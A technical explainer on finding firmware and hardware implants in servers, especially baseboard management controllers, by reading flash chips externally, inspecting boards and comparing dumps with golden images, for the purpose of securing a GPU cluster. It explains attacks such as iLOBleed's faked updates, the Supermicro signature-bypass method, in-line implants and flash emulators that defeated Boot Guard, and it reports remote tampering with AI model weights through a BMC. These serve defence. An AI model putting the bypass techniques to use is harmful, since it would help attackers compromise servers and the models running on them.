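# Detecting server implants by external flash read-out and physical board inspection

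## What server implants are and why a server's own report is not enough

A server implant is an unauthorised change to a server's firmware or hardware that gives someone else lasting access or control. Firmware is software stored in a device's own non-volatile memory (memory that keeps its contents without power) that runs before or underneath the operating system. Much of a server's firmware is stored in SPI flash, small memory chips on the circuit board that other chips read over a simple serial connection. Wiping the disks and reinstalling the operating system does not change these chips, so an attacker who has altered their contents still has access when the server restarts.

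One of these flash chips belongs to the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer inside the server that lets administrators manage the machine remotely. HPE calls its version iLO, and Dell calls its version iDRAC. The security company Synacktiv describes HPE's iLO 4 as an ARM processor fully independent of the server's main processor, with its own flash chip and working memory. Eclypsium's *The iLOBleed Implant* explains that a BMC also has its own network capability and power, so it keeps working while the server is off.

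The BMC has almost total control over the host, meaning the server proper with its main processors and operating system. It can switch the host off and on, give it a virtual disk to boot from, open a remote console and write new firmware, according to Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login*. On HPE machines that includes the host's boot firmware, so an intruder in the BMC can put a second implant there. NVIDIA, whose DGX H100 servers rely on BMCs, calls them a "potential compromise plane" and warns that an intruder who persists there is often difficult or even impossible to detect.

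All the calculations that follow use an example cluster of 100,000 GPUs, the processors that do most of the work in training and running AI models, in 12,500 servers of eight GPUs each. The cluster contains at least 12,500 BMCs. They do no AI work themselves, but each can reboot a server or rewrite its software.

### Where an implant can sit

A firmware implant is altered code or data in a device's non-volatile memory. A hardware implant is a physical part that has been added, swapped or altered. Classifying implants by location is more useful to an inspector, because location determines what there is to see.

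| Where the implant sits | Kind | What differs from a clean server |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of an SPI flash chip | Firmware | The bytes in the chip; the board looks the same |
| Memory inside another chip, such as a controller that stores its own code | Firmware | Bytes that a read-out of the SPI flash does not reach; the board looks the same |
| An extra part on the board | Hardware | One component too many |
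| A swapped chip in the original's place | Hardware | The inside of the package, and perhaps its markings; the number of parts is right |
| A part between the layers of the board | Hardware | The inside of the board; the surface may look right |

An in-line implant is a hardware implant that sits on the connection between a flash chip and the processor that reads it, and alters the data in transit. It defeats a check on firmware because the processor receives different bytes from the clean ones stored on the chip.

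To find physical changes, an inspector needs a reference to compare the board with. One such reference is a golden board, which is a physical board, or its design files, that the owner trusts to be unaltered. Another is the bill of materials, the manufacturer's list of every component on the board and its position. A component-count audit checks the board against this list for extra, missing or different parts.

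Implants also differ in when they are installed. Seeding means planting them during manufacture, before anyone knows which unit will go to which buyer. Interdiction means intercepting a chosen buyer's shipment and altering it in transit. Bloomberg's disputed reporting on Supermicro boards alleged seeding, and leaked American intelligence documents describe interdiction. If someone has seeded a whole production run, a second board from that run is useless to an inspector as a reference, since the two altered boards will match. If the implant was added by interdiction, a second board from the same run, bought through another channel, may be an excellent reference, but the altered units could be a handful among thousands, so a small sample will probably miss them. An intruder can also write a firmware implant into a server after delivery, even one that has been running in its rack for years.

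### Three ways to learn what firmware a device holds

The easiest way for an administrator to check a BMC's firmware is to open its web page or query it over the network, which returns a version number and a log of past updates. Code inside the BMC generates that report, so an intruder who has replaced the code also controls the report.

An owner can instead run a program on the server that copies the raw contents of the flash chip and scans them. The program's request still passes through hardware and low-level code on the same machine, and *Detect Me If You Can* (Haruyama, 2022) showed that altered firmware can replace the bytes before they reach the scanner. According to the paper, a separate programmer attached to the chip avoids this deception but is "not scalable". Both the version number and the bytes from such a program count as self-report, which means any statement about a device's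 firmware or parts that the device itself produces or passes on.

In external read-out, a technician connects separate equipment to the flash chip and copies its contents without running any code stored on the server. This copy is a file of raw bytes called a dump. The technician compares it with a golden image, a firmware file that the owner trusts to be clean.

### iLOBleed: a faked update

An implant can make a server report a firmware update that never happened. On 28 December 2021, the Tehran security company Amnpardaz published its analysis of one such implant, iLOBleed, which it had found while investigating incidents in Iran from 2020 onwards. The attackers had added a module to the firmware of HPE's iLO controllers. When an administrator tried to install a newer version, the module silently blocked the installation and simulated a successful one "with all the right messages and logs",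 according to the Amnpardaz report, as quoted in SecurityWeek's *Sophisticated iLOBleed Rootkit Targets HP Servers*. The web console then displayed the version number the administrator expected.

The standard advice is to keep firmware up to date and check the version afterwards. An administrator who followed it ended up with a server that displayed the new version number while running the old code and the implant.

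The attackers' one visible mistake was that the implant still showed an old design of the iLO interface. The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers* quotes Amnpardaz's observation that HPE had changed the interface's look considerably between versions. Eclypsium reprints a login page in the style of version 2.30 but labelled 2.55. Hulshof (2021), in *DIVD-2021-00039*, a case file from a Dutch non-profit response team, also notes that the attackers had failed to use the latest interface image. Amnpardaz recommended looking for this mismatch as the best way to find the implant, but warned that the attackers might correct it later. A server's self-report is therefore still worth reading, because an inconsistency in it is good evidence of tampering. A consistent report is much weaker evidence that the server is clean, since another attacker could simply copy the right login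 page.

An external read-out would have detected the implant even without the mistake. The dump would have contained old code and a foreign module, so comparing it with HPE's file for the displayed version would have immediately revealed a mismatch.

The implant could enter through the iLO network port or, if the attacker had administrator rights there, through the server's operating system, so infection was possible even with the iLO network cable unplugged. It also survived reinstallation of the operating system, and because the attackers had set it to wipe the server's disks at intervals, it would have destroyed the new system too. According to Eclypsium, the implant affected HPE's Gen8 and Gen9 servers, and Gen10 servers could be at risk if an attacker could restore older, vulnerable firmware. SecurityWeek notes that Gen10 owners can block such downgrades with a setting that is off by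 default.

Most of what the public knows about iLOBleed comes from one company, Amnpardaz, which named no victims. Security Affairs quotes the company as saying that this was the first real-world malware found in iLO firmware "as far as we know". Amnpardaz did publish things that others could check, including file checksums, according to Critical Insight's *The ILOBleed Vulnerability and IPMI Network Security*. Amnpardaz's *What is iLO?* describes software the company offers that dumps iLO firmware and compares it with a list of known good versions. This is much better than relying on a version number, but if the tool reads the firmware through the running controller, it has the weakness that Haruyama demonstrated.

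### Signatures, attestation and the Supermicro flaws

Manufacturers' main defence against altered firmware is the digital signature. The vendor computes a hash of the firmware, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte changes, and signs it with a private key. The device holds the matching public key and rejects any image whose signature is invalid. It can make this check before writing an update to flash, and again at every start, when a root of trust (a small piece of code or circuitry that an attacker should be unable to change) verifies the next piece of code before running it. In attestation, a security chip records hashes of the code that loads as the machine starts, signs the record and passes it to a remote verifier, who compares it with the expected values. All of this is much harder to forge than a version number, but it is still self-report, because the device does the hashing.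 The verifier receives only what the measuring code recorded, so the result is only as reliable as that code and every check that protects it.

In 2025, Binarly, which sells firmware-security tools, tested one such check, the one that guards BMC updates on Supermicro boards. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) describes the procedure. The BMC takes the public key from its own flash chip, reads a table that lists the regions of the new firmware, hashes the signed regions together and tests the signature against the result. But the table was part of the uploaded image. An attacker with administrative access to the BMC could copy the genuine code to another part of the image, point the table at that copy, and put altered code where the BMC would run it. The hash was still correct, so the BMC accepted the image.

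NVIDIA's security researchers found the original flaw, and Supermicro issued a fix in January 2025. Binarly bypassed that fix and found a similar flaw in a different version of the check on other Supermicro boards. It disclosed both in September 2025 (catalogued as CVE-2025-7937 and CVE-2025-6198). Supermicro fixed those, and Binarly bypassed the new fixes too. Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* reports that an attacker could also trick an administrator into installing the altered image, and that the consequences are complete control of the BMC, access to the host's operating system and persistence across BMC restarts.

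The X13SEM-F's documentation advertises a root of trust, but Ivanov confirmed that a modified kernel, the core of the BMC's operating system, passed validation and ran on the board. At start-up, the board verified only the bootloader, the code that loads the kernel.

Supermicro released another round of patches in January 2026. Ivanov (2026), in *Have you patched?*, examined them on two boards and judged that they work and also block a return to the vulnerable versions. But he noted that Supermicro had not replaced the signing keys. He also noted that on the X13SEM-F the new check runs inside the BMC's ordinary operating system, while the old one ran in a protected environment, so an attacker who already has full control of the BMC could potentially bypass it. In that case, the owner could not rely on the BMC's own report that its firmware is genuine.

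Binarly has a commercial interest in alarming findings, but it published working demonstrations, and Supermicro confirmed the flaws and issued patches. The findings are fairly encouraging for external inspection, because an image that exploited these flaws to pass the signature check still differed from the vendor's file, and a byte-by-byte comparison of a dump would have shown the difference.

### How exposed these controllers are in 2026

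All of this requires an attacker to have access to the BMC. HD Moore, co-founder of the security company runZero, presented measurements of this exposure at the DEF CON 34 hacker conference in 2026. Network World reports that he found about 51,000 devices on the public internet that answered queries in IPMI, a long-established protocol for managing servers remotely. Of these, 23,000 to 25,000 returned a password hash to anyone who requested it, which an attacker can then try to crack. Help Net Security reports that the security company Lava separately counted 36,872 exposed controllers and 24,650 that leaked password hashes. Two of the addresses Lava tested belonged to an American provider of GPU servers, and the researchers recovered the factory-set passwords for both. The provider closed the gap after Lava reported it.

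Most BMCs sit on internal networks. According to the slides of Moore's talk *Lights Out*, an attacker could trivially take over 12% of the BMCs on those networks, or 30% once the flaws Moore newly found are counted. On the public internet, the share rises from 8% to 21%. "Trivially" covers default or weak passwords, login bypasses that give greater privileges, and remote code execution. The internal figure comes from an anonymised sample of runZero's customers, so multiplying it by the example cluster's 12,500 servers would be a mistake. A careful operator puts management traffic on a separate network and changes the factory passwords. Still, some of the flaws are in OpenBMC, open-source BMC firmware used by Supermicro's newest servers, NVIDIA's BlueField processors and several large cloud companies, so GPU clusters are not safe just because they are newer.

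In October 2026 the security company Eclypsium, with NVIDIA's cooperation, showed what an attacker in this position could do to an AI model. The researchers remotely altered a model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, on an NVIDIA platform. The attack took less than a minute. In one test the model then gave a far higher probability for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another, a model on the tampered hardware told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* carries CNN's account of the demonstration.

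The attacker also generally needed network access to a BMC or to a data processing unit (DPU, an auxiliary processor that helps to run the data centre), and the operator had to have certain protections switched off. An NVIDIA spokesperson told CNN that the scenarios contained nothing new to the industry and that strong memory-access protections block the attack. In Eclypsium's own announcement, *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure*, Garland (2026) stresses that the compromise was not visible to traditional security controls. That finding suits Eclypsium, which sells integrity monitoring for AI infrastructure. The company had also joined NVIDIA's programme for start-ups the year before (Eclypsium, 2025), so neither party to the demonstration was disinterested.

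The demonstration shows what an intruder can do with control of a DPU or BMC. As CNN describes it, the attack changed code and data in the machine's working memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. Nothing in that description requires a change to a flash chip, so an inspector who read the chips afterwards might find nothing changed. External read-out can find an implant that gives an intruder lasting access, but it may well find no trace of a one-time intrusion.

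### The inference and its premises

Instead of relying on a server's own report, an owner can send technicians to read its flash chips and examine its boards. Concluding that a server has no implant because it passed this inspection, or that a cluster is clean because the inspected servers were clean, depends on five premises.

1. The bytes read are the bytes that run. An in-line implant makes this false, and so does a processor that takes part of its code from memory inside another chip.

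2. The reference is clean, and inspectors can tell normal variation from tampering. A golden image copied from a server that already carried the implant will match every other server that carries it. In the other direction, flash chips also hold settings, logs and serial numbers, so two clean servers of the same model seldom give identical dumps.

3. Comparing boards reveals added or swapped parts. How far this holds is a matter of sensitivity, the probability that an inspection flags a server that does carry an implant. There is no reason to expect the same sensitivity for an extra component on the surface as for a substitute chip with the right markings.

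4. What the inspectors examined stands for what they did not. Within one server this concerns the chips that nobody read. Across the example cluster it concerns the thousands of servers that nobody opened.

5. Nothing changes afterwards. A BMC that accepts updates over the network can receive altered firmware an hour after the technician has closed the lid, and iLOBleed needed only an administrator account on the host.

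## Reading flash chips with an external programmer

An external programmer is a small device, usually attached to a laptop by USB, that reads and writes flash chips without using the machine they belong to. Engineers mostly use programmers to install new firmware or rescue a board that no longer starts. An inspector only needs to read the chip and save a copy of its contents, called a dump. The first premise is that the bytes in the dump are the bytes that run. This is false if the dump doesn't match the chip's contents, or if the processor receives something other than what the chip holds.

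Reading the same chip by software looks much easier. *Moving From Common-Sense Knowledge About UEFI To Actually Dumping UEFI Firmware*, by Carlsbad and Liba, explains how a program on the server reads the whole chip through the server's own flash controller, up to 64 bytes at a time. In *Subverting your server through its BMC*, Périgaud, Gazet and Czarny describe a similar tool they built for HPE's iLO 4. The tool copied the BMC's flash over the network and compared the copy with known good versions. They called this a best-effort check, since the data still comes from the system being checked.

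### Finding the chip and connecting to it

The technician first has to find the right chip. According to Carlsbad and Liba, a modern motherboard usually has a pair of 16 MB flash chips that hold the firmware for the host's boot process, the network port and Intel's Management Engine, a small separate processor inside Intel chipsets. The BMC's flash is usually a separate chip. Board documentation shows which chip is which. Without it, the technician has to go by the part numbers printed on the chips and their position on the board.

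The chip's part number leads to its datasheet, which gives the capacity, pin layout and supply voltage. For example, Macronix's *MX25L25645G* (2018) describes a 32 MiB chip that runs on 2.7 to 3.6 volts, while Macronix's *MX25U25643G* (2021) describes a chip of the same capacity that runs on 1.8 volts. A programmer set to the first chip's voltage may destroy the second chip.

Next, the technician pulls every power cord, takes out the coin-cell battery and waits about half a minute for the capacitors to discharge. Shutting down the operating system is not enough, because the BMC keeps running as long as a power cord is plugged in.

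The programmer connects most easily to a header, a group of pins that some boards have for reaching the flash chip. flashrom's *In-System Programming*, part of the documentation of an open-source program for reading and writing flash, notes that such headers are often labeled "ISP" or "SPI". On a board without one, a spring clip that costs $20 to $50 can grip the legs of the chip. Macronix also sells its 32 MiB chip in two packages without legs. A clip slips off the flat one, so the technician has to press a probe against its contacts. The other has 24 solder balls underneath, which neither a clip nor a probe can reach.

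A few boards hold the flash chip in a socket, so the technician can lift it out. If the chip is soldered on and the technician cannot reach its contacts, they have to desolder it, read it in an adaptor and solder it back. DediProg's product page for its $350 *SF600Plus-G2 SPI NOR Flash Programmer* lists several dozen adaptors for different chip packages. Desoldering gives the cleanest copy because it separates the chip from the rest of the board. But it heats an expensive board, and few owners would want it done to thousands of working servers.

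An owner who expects to read the same chips again could fit a permanent connector. Boot Security Mastery Conference's *Flashkeeper* (2026) announces a flexible adapter for PCs that stays on top of the flash chip and brings its contacts out within a technician's reach. This would make later inspections much quicker. But it also adds a part to the connection that an inspector worries about, so the owner would have to add it to the bill of materials and photograph it on the day of fitting.

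Once connected, the programmer reads the chip's ID. The Macronix chip returns one byte for the manufacturer and two for the model. If the ID doesn't match the printed part number, the most likely cause is a bad contact, but someone may also have fitted a different chip. flashrom's manual recommends running this identification step on its own the first time anyone uses the program on a machine.

### One command for the whole chip

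The simplest SPI connection has four signal wires. One selects the chip, one carries a clock signal, one carries commands to the chip, and one carries data back. To read, the programmer selects the chip and sends an eight-bit READ command followed by a starting address. The chip then sends one bit per clock cycle, advancing through the addresses automatically until the programmer deselects it. According to Macronix, a single READ can return the entire memory.

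A 32 MiB chip holds 33,554,432 bytes, or 268,435,456 bits. Reading them at one bit per tick and 20 million ticks per second (20 MHz) takes at least 13.4 seconds. The command and address add at most 40 ticks, or two millionths of a second.

Many chips can also send data on four wires at once, which cuts the minimum to 3.4 seconds at the same clock speed. On the Macronix chip, the programmer has to set a bit in the chip's status register before it can use the four-wire READ. An inspector who wants to leave the chip as it was should note the register's value first or use the slower read.

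DediProg publishes times for reading whole chips with four of its programmers, two of which share a set of figures. The table compares these times with the calculated minimum for reading over one wire at 20 MHz.

| Chip capacity | Minimum, one wire at 20 MHz | SF600 and SF600Plus | SF700 | SF600Plus-G2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 MiB | 6.7 s | 8.2 s | 7.3 s | 4.1 s |
| 32 MiB | 13.4 s | 15.8 s | 14.0 s | 7.5 s |
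| 64 MiB | 26.8 s | 29.6 s | 26.1 s | 13.8 s |
| 128 MiB | 53.7 s | 57.2 s | 50.3 s | 26.2 s |

All four programmers used four wires, yet the three older models took roughly as long as the calculated minimum for one wire at 20 MHz. If they ran at 25 MHz, the clock speed DediProg gives for its writing tests, four wires could have delivered 32 MiB in 2.7 seconds. Passing the data through the programmer to the computer probably takes most of the time.

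These are a manufacturer's figures for its own products, and they assume a good connection. With long wires or a loose clip, the technician has to slow the clock until the reads are reliable. At 5 MHz on one wire, reading the 32 MiB chip takes at least 54 seconds. The cheapest hobby programmers can take several minutes.

Reaching a flash chip indirectly is far slower. Microchip's *Sample Programming and SmartDebug Times Using FlashPro5 and FlashPro6* lists times of 7 minutes to almost 2 hours for checking just 10 MB of SPI flash over JTAG, an interface for programming and debugging chips, depending on the programmer and clock speed. If the data also has to pass through another chip on the board, the read is no longer independent of the server.

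Opening the server, finding the chip and getting a good contact will usually take far longer than reading the chip over a direct connection.

### Two reads, a hash and a record

A single bad contact can corrupt a dump, so the technician reads the chip at least twice, ideally reseating the clip between reads because a badly seated clip may cause the same error both times. The technician then hashes each dump and compares the results. If the hashes match, random errors are practically ruled out, since they would have to affect the same bits in both reads. If they differ, the technician cleans the contacts, slows the clock and starts again.

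Reading a chip twice and comparing the dumps does not reveal errors that occur in both reads. The READ command's default three-byte address can reach only 16 MiB, half of a 32 MiB chip. A programmer that reads in blocks and never switches to four-byte addresses would read the first half twice. The dump would have the right size and the same hash every time, but the second half of the chip's contents would be missing. An inspector who finds two identical halves in a dump should check the programmer's settings before suspecting an attacker.

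Even a correct dump omits some of what the chip stores. The Macronix chip has a separate 512-byte area, meant for serial numbers, which the factory or the customer can lock permanently. The chip does not allow access to its main memory while this area is open, so the programmer has to read the two separately. The area is too small for a BMC's operating system, but a complete record should include it, along with the registers that control write protection.

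The technician's equipment also needs checking, because an attacker who controlled the inspection laptop could make every server look clean. Keeping the laptop off the network helps, as does repeating a sample of the reads with a different computer and another make of programmer. The team can also read a chip with known contents at the start and end of each day to confirm that the cable and settings still work.

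The last step is to write a custody record, which should identify the server, the board and the chip's position, and include the printed part number, the chip's response to the identification command, the clock speed, the time, the file's hash and the names of the people present. Analysts may compare the file with a golden image weeks later in another building. If two people sign the hash beside the open server, nobody can replace the file unnoticed before then.

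### When the board gets in the way

Most problems with using a clip arise because the flash chip stays connected to the rest of the board. The programmer normally powers the chip it is reading. On some boards the chip's supply pin also feeds other components, and *Flashing firmware externally supplying no power*, from the open-source firmware project coreboot, warns that powering the chip can then power up the whole board. Other chips then start using the flash, which blocks the programmer. A coreboot (2012) mailing-list message adds that the rest of the board may draw so much current that it damages the programmer, or that the voltage may drop too low for the flash chip to work.

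The software developer Jessie Frazelle ran into both problems on a real BMC. *Tales from Firmware Camp* (Frazelle, 2019) describes a two-day hackathon at which her group tried to put open-source firmware on a Supermicro X10SLM-F board she had bought on eBay. At first, they read the BMC's 16 MB flash chip without difficulty, using a DediProg SF100. The dump contained recognisable text, including the word "linux", a network address and boot commands.

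The group then wrote several versions of new firmware to the chip. None of them worked, and eventually the programmer could no longer write to the chip. When the board was on, the BMC was using the chip, which can communicate with only one device at a time. When the board was off, the programmer had to power the entire board and couldn't supply enough power.

Felix Held, another participant, had with him a small board that sits between the mainboard and the flash chip and stops the mainboard and the programmer from interfering with each other. He had presented it in *creating an affordable alternative to SPI flash emulators for firmware development* (2019), a talk at the same conference. To fit it, one of the group had to desolder the chip. The programmer could then write to the chip again, but when Frazelle restored the original firmware and read it back, the two files did not match. She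 suspected that they had been writing too fast, and when she repeated the process at the slowest setting, the files matched. The mainboard still did not start, and by then the hackathon was over.

Frazelle's trouble began when she was writing to the chip, which an inspector does not do. But a read uses the same wires and power supply, so it can fail for the same reasons. Her experience also shows that one good read does not guarantee the next, even on the same board. If an inspector gets matching dumps from ten servers and only errors from the eleventh, the eleventh counts as unread and is worth a second attempt with a soldering iron.

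Several workarounds avoid desoldering. flashrom's documentation suggests disconnecting the programmer's supply wire, powering the board from the server's own power supply, and holding the board in reset so that its processors do not run. This fails on some Intel chipsets, which reset only when the signal changes and then resume running. Their Management Engine reads and writes the flash, which interferes with the programmer. The technician can then send repeated reset pulses, unplug the processor's power connector, or remove the processor or the memory. If the programmer can monitor the connection, the technician may be able to confirm that traffic has stopped.

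coreboot's documentation recommends another method, which is to put the machine to sleep so that the flash chip has power while the main processor is off. That may work well for the host's boot firmware. For the BMC's flash it is a poor idea, because a sleeping server is exactly the state in which the BMC keeps running. The BMC would compete for the chip, and code stored on the server would be running during a read that is supposed to do without it. For this chip, an inspector should prefer a dead board, a BMC held reliably in reset, or a desoldered chip.

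### Memory that resists the method

The SPI flash chips described so far are NOR flash, which is convenient to inspect because the same address reliably returns the same byte. Much of a server's other firmware is harder to read. Périgaud and colleagues found that HPE's update system for iLO 4 can send new code to programmable logic chips, small microcontrollers that manage power and drives, and as many as four power supplies. A dump of the BMC's flash does not include the code already installed in those parts.

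NAND flash is denser and cheaper than NOR but less reliable. A new NAND chip usually has some faulty blocks, and individual bits change over time, so the system stores error-correction data and avoids the faulty blocks. Two chips with the same firmware therefore give different raw dumps, and the inspector has to know the layout and the correction scheme to reconstruct the files. Périgaud and colleagues report that iLO 4's firmware is stored on a NAND chip. DediProg's current programmer can read NAND chips that have an SPI connection, so the difficulty with those chips is mostly interpreting the dump.

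An eMMC chip is a harder case because it combines NAND memory with a controller in one package. The controller runs its own firmware and decides which physical block to return for each request. An inspector who reads the chip with external equipment therefore still relies on that firmware to return the memory's contents accurately, even with the package out of the server and in an adaptor.

Microcontrollers often store their code inside the same chip that runs it. Some external programmers can connect to them, and DediProg sells one that handles both microcontrollers and programmable logic. But manufacturers commonly turn on read protection to stop competitors from copying their code. A technician can then typically erase the chip and write new firmware, but cannot read the old code. If the vendor will supply the firmware, an owner might choose to rewrite the chip, which would leave it clean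 but destroy any evidence it held.

If the firmware is encrypted, the inspector can copy it exactly but learn very little from the copy. The inspector can still compare the dump with the vendor's file byte by byte if every server of that model stores the same encrypted file. If each server encrypts its firmware with its own key, two clean servers will have completely different dumps, and the inspector needs the keys or the vendor's help.

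Some servers have a security chip that guards the flash. Hudson (2018), in *Modchips of the State*, mentions Google's Titan, which checks the contents of the flash before the machine starts, and Microsoft's Project Cerberus, whose firmware is open and whose keys the owner can replace. These chips are good defences against altered firmware, but they complicate inspection because they may control the wires that the programmer needs. They also run code that is not stored in the flash they guard, so a clean dump doesn't show whether the security chip has been altered.

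An owner can still learn something about all these stores from signatures, attestation or the vendor. But the inspection record should list every store that nobody read, because inspectors who report "we read the flash" may easily have left half of a server's firmware unread.

### In-line implants and substituted chips

When the hackathon ended, Frazelle's flash chip had the right contents, but the board would not start. She planned to debug it with a logic analyser, which records the signals on a wire, to find out whether the BMC was receiving the right data from the chip. An inspector would want to check the same thing, because a dump shows only what the chip sent to the programmer, which may differ from what the BMC receives.

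In his talk, Hudson asked whether an implant like the one in Bloomberg's Supermicro story was technically possible, and said he did not know whether the story was true. He concluded that an in-line implant between the flash chip and the BMC is plausible, and that an external programmer would not reveal it, because the dump would match the vendor's file exactly while the BMC ran something else.

Hudson estimated that his hardware prototype worked about once in 80 attempts, and a simulated version about half the time. He blamed his limited skill in electronics and thought better engineering would make the implant reliable. That is plausible, given what intelligence agencies can spend, but his prototype does not prove it. An owner can reasonably doubt that reliable implants of this kind are common. The argument about the programmer still holds, because the flash contents remain clean however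 well the implant works.

A substituted flash chip is a different problem because the dump itself is false. *spispy* (2019), a later talk by Hudson, presents an open-source device that stands in for a flash chip so that firmware developers can avoid spending minutes rewriting a real one after every change. Hudson and Peter Bosch used this approach against Boot Guard, Intel's check on the host's firmware at start-up. Their device supplied genuine data while the machine checked the signature and different data when it ran the code. Heymans's *NORbert* presents a newer open-source emulator that can automate tests for this kind of weakness.

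A chip that can return different data at different times could also return clean data every time a programmer reads it. Reading it twice would produce two identical clean dumps, and desoldering it would not help, since the inspector would then be reading the same chip in an adaptor. The public devices are development tools, and Hudson's ran on a separate circuit board attached with a clip, which an inspector would easily notice. An attacker would have to fit the same function into something that looks like an ordinary flash chip. This is probably much harder than altering the contents of a real one, and neither talk reports such a chip in a production server.

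How far the first premise holds therefore depends on the attacker. Someone who breaks in over the network, as the iLOBleed attackers could, is able to rewrite a flash chip but cannot solder anything, so a good external read-out is very strong evidence about the chips it covers. An attacker who has handled the server, in the factory or in transit, can choose a method that leaves the flash untouched. A clean dump is then much weaker evidence, and the inspector needs another kind of check.

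### Measuring at the BMC, replacing the flash and inspecting the board

The most direct check is to start the board, record the data that arrives at the BMC, and compare it with the dump at the same addresses. Any difference means that something altered the data in transit, or that the flash chip itself returned different data than it did for the dump. Hudson points out that an analyser at the flash chip's end would record correct data, because the alteration happens further along. The inspector therefore has to measure at the BMC's own contacts, which are solder balls underneath the chip, and Hudson considers this much more difficult.

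It also shows only what happened during one start of one board, and nobody will do this to 12,500 servers. It might still be worthwhile against seeding, since a laboratory that takes apart two or three boards has a good chance of finding a change made to the whole production run, but it is of little use against interdiction.

An owner can also replace the flash chips with new ones bought through another channel and programmed in-house. Hudson reports that many "high assurance sites" do this. Writing a chip takes longer than reading it, but not prohibitively long. DediProg lists 47 seconds to write and check a 32 MiB chip with its newest programmer, and 157 seconds for another maker's chip of the same size with the SF100, the model that Frazelle used. These times don't include soldering.

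Replacing the flash chip removes any altered firmware on it, or the chip itself if it was a substitute, even if the inspectors would never have recognised either. It does not remove an in-line implant, which is outside the flash chip. Hudson notes that a new chip might disable the implant by accident if its firmware layout differs enough from the one the implant was designed for, but an owner cannot count on that. The old chip also holds settings and serial numbers specific to that server, and a technician who copies them without checking may carry an attacker's changes to the new chip. It is better to enter them afresh and to keep the old chip, which may be the only evidence that anything was wrong.

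An in-line implant has to be somewhere on or inside the board, so board inspection with photographs, component counts and X-rays may find it even when the flash is clean. A read-out also finds altered firmware on a board that looks perfect. To evade both methods, an attacker has to avoid changing the stored bytes or visibly changing the board, which is considerably harder than avoiding only one of these.

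According to Hudson, an X-ray would show an implant between the board's layers or a chip disguised as a resistor, but it would not necessarily distinguish two chips with the same markings and different internals. A substituted flash chip could be such a part, and the owner can deal with it by replacing the flash. There is no equally simple remedy for an altered BMC. It may look right from outside and load clean firmware from a clean flash chip, but still do what an attacker wants.

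## Golden images and how to compare a dump with one

A golden image is useful only if it is clean and inspectors can tell normal variation from tampering. It must also match the server's board. Intel released version 3.02-6 of the BMC firmware for its M50FCP server board in July 2026 (Intel, 2026). Intel's release notes for a sister board, the D50DNP, list the same source code revisions but a different firmware file. An inspector who used one board's file to check the other would find differences on every clean server.

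### Four sources for a golden image

The vendor's release file is usually the best place to start. Intel offers two for the M50FCP, a complete image for programming the chip directly and an update file for sending to a running BMC. The complete image is the better reference for a dump because an update file may leave out parts of the chip's contents or arrange them differently.

Intel also publishes a SHA-1 checksum for each file, so a customer can confirm that the download is intact. Researchers have constructed two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, a weakness that someone who prepares both files in advance, such as an insider at the vendor, could exploit. An outsider still has no practical way to make an altered file match a checksum that Intel has already published. But if the file and the checksum come from the same website, an attacker who controls the site can replace both.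 Comparing the file's hash with one that another customer computed months earlier is a much better test.

The attack that defeats this source is to put the implant into the release itself, before the vendor signs and publishes it.

An owner can instead dump one of the first servers to arrive and keep that dump as the reference. This helps when the vendor publishes no complete image, and the dump also records the settings the server arrived with. The method fails if that server already carried an implant, either from the factory or from interception on the way. Even then, the dump can show whether the firmware has changed since delivery. The dump becomes obsolete with the first firmware update.

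A third option is to read many servers and treat the most common contents as clean. If someone intercepted 20 servers of the example cluster and altered their firmware, those 20 would differ from the other 12,480. The method fails if someone put the same implant in every server, because all the dumps would match. An intruder who controls the management network could also write the same implant to most of the fleet, and the clean servers would then look suspicious. It is therefore safer not to judge a dump by how common it is. If the dumps fall into two groups, the analysts should find a vendor release that accounts for each group, whatever its size.

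The most demanding option is to build the firmware from its source code and compare the result with the dump. This exposes tampering with the vendor's build computers, because the owner's build would lack the change. It would not reveal a backdoor in the source code or one added by a corrupted compiler that both the vendor and the owner use. Margin Research's *Firmly Rooted in Hardware* (2022) warns that an attacker could hide a backdoor as a subtle logic bug that works only under several conditions, and that such bugs are very hard to find in poorly written code.

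Different attacks defeat different sources, so it makes sense to use more than one of these sources. For example, if an early unit's code matches the vendor's file, that code cannot contain a factory implant unless the vendor's release contains it too.

### Why one hash of the whole chip fails

A working server writes to its own flash, so the simplest comparison, hashing the dump and the golden image, will almost never produce a match.

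Judging by Intel's change log, a BMC stores user accounts, passwords, certificates, licence keys, debug logs and network addresses. In one entry, a sensor fault sent the BMC into recovery and changed its network addresses to random ones. A clean server's dump can therefore differ from its neighbours' dumps and from its own of a week earlier. If 12,500 clean servers have 12,500 different hashes, a different hash doesn't show that a server has been altered.

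Margin Research notes that even the gaps that hold no data may differ, with the byte 0x00 in one copy and 0xFF in the other. Erased flash reads as 0xFF, while the program that assembled the vendor's file may have filled the same gap with zeros. Some systems also use wear levelling, which spreads writes across the chip so that no part wears out early. As a result, the same data is in different places on different servers. Old versions of a file can remain on the chip long after the system has stopped using them.

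A chip may also hold two complete copies of the firmware, one in use and one for recovery. Another entry in Intel's log describes a BMC that fell back to its backup version during a test of repeated resets. The copies can have different version numbers, so the inspector may need two golden images for one dump. The backup needs checking too, because an attacker could alter only that copy and then make the main one fail.

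Hashes work well once analysts have divided the dump into regions. A region that holds only code should have the same hash on every server running the same firmware version, so thousands of dumps produce a handful of hashes, and an unusual one is easy to spot.

### One dump, region by region

An Intel server's host boot flash is a convenient example because Intel's chipsets use a standard layout. If the board has two flash chips, the analysts first join the two dumps in the right order, because the layout table on the first chip covers both.

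| Region | What must match exactly | What the analysts must parse | What may stay unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout table | Region boundaries and access rights | Settings that depend on the board's configuration | Very little |
| Code volumes | Every module in the vendor's release | Logos and any serial numbers stored among the code | Flaws in the genuine code |
| Management Engine | Its code | Version numbers and factory settings | Data it has encrypted for this machine |
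| Network controller's area | Its firmware | The network address | Very little |
| Variable store | Nothing as a whole | Each setting, security key and log entry | Values in undocumented formats |
| Unused space | Erased bytes (0xFF), or the vendor's padding | Remains of older firmware | Remains that nobody can identify |

The analysts start with the layout table, which Intel calls the flash descriptor, because it gives the position of everything else and sets which processor may read or write each region. If the table lets the host write to the Management Engine's region but the vendor's file does not, the difference needs an explanation, even if all the code matches. An attacker may have opened that access to make it easier to return.

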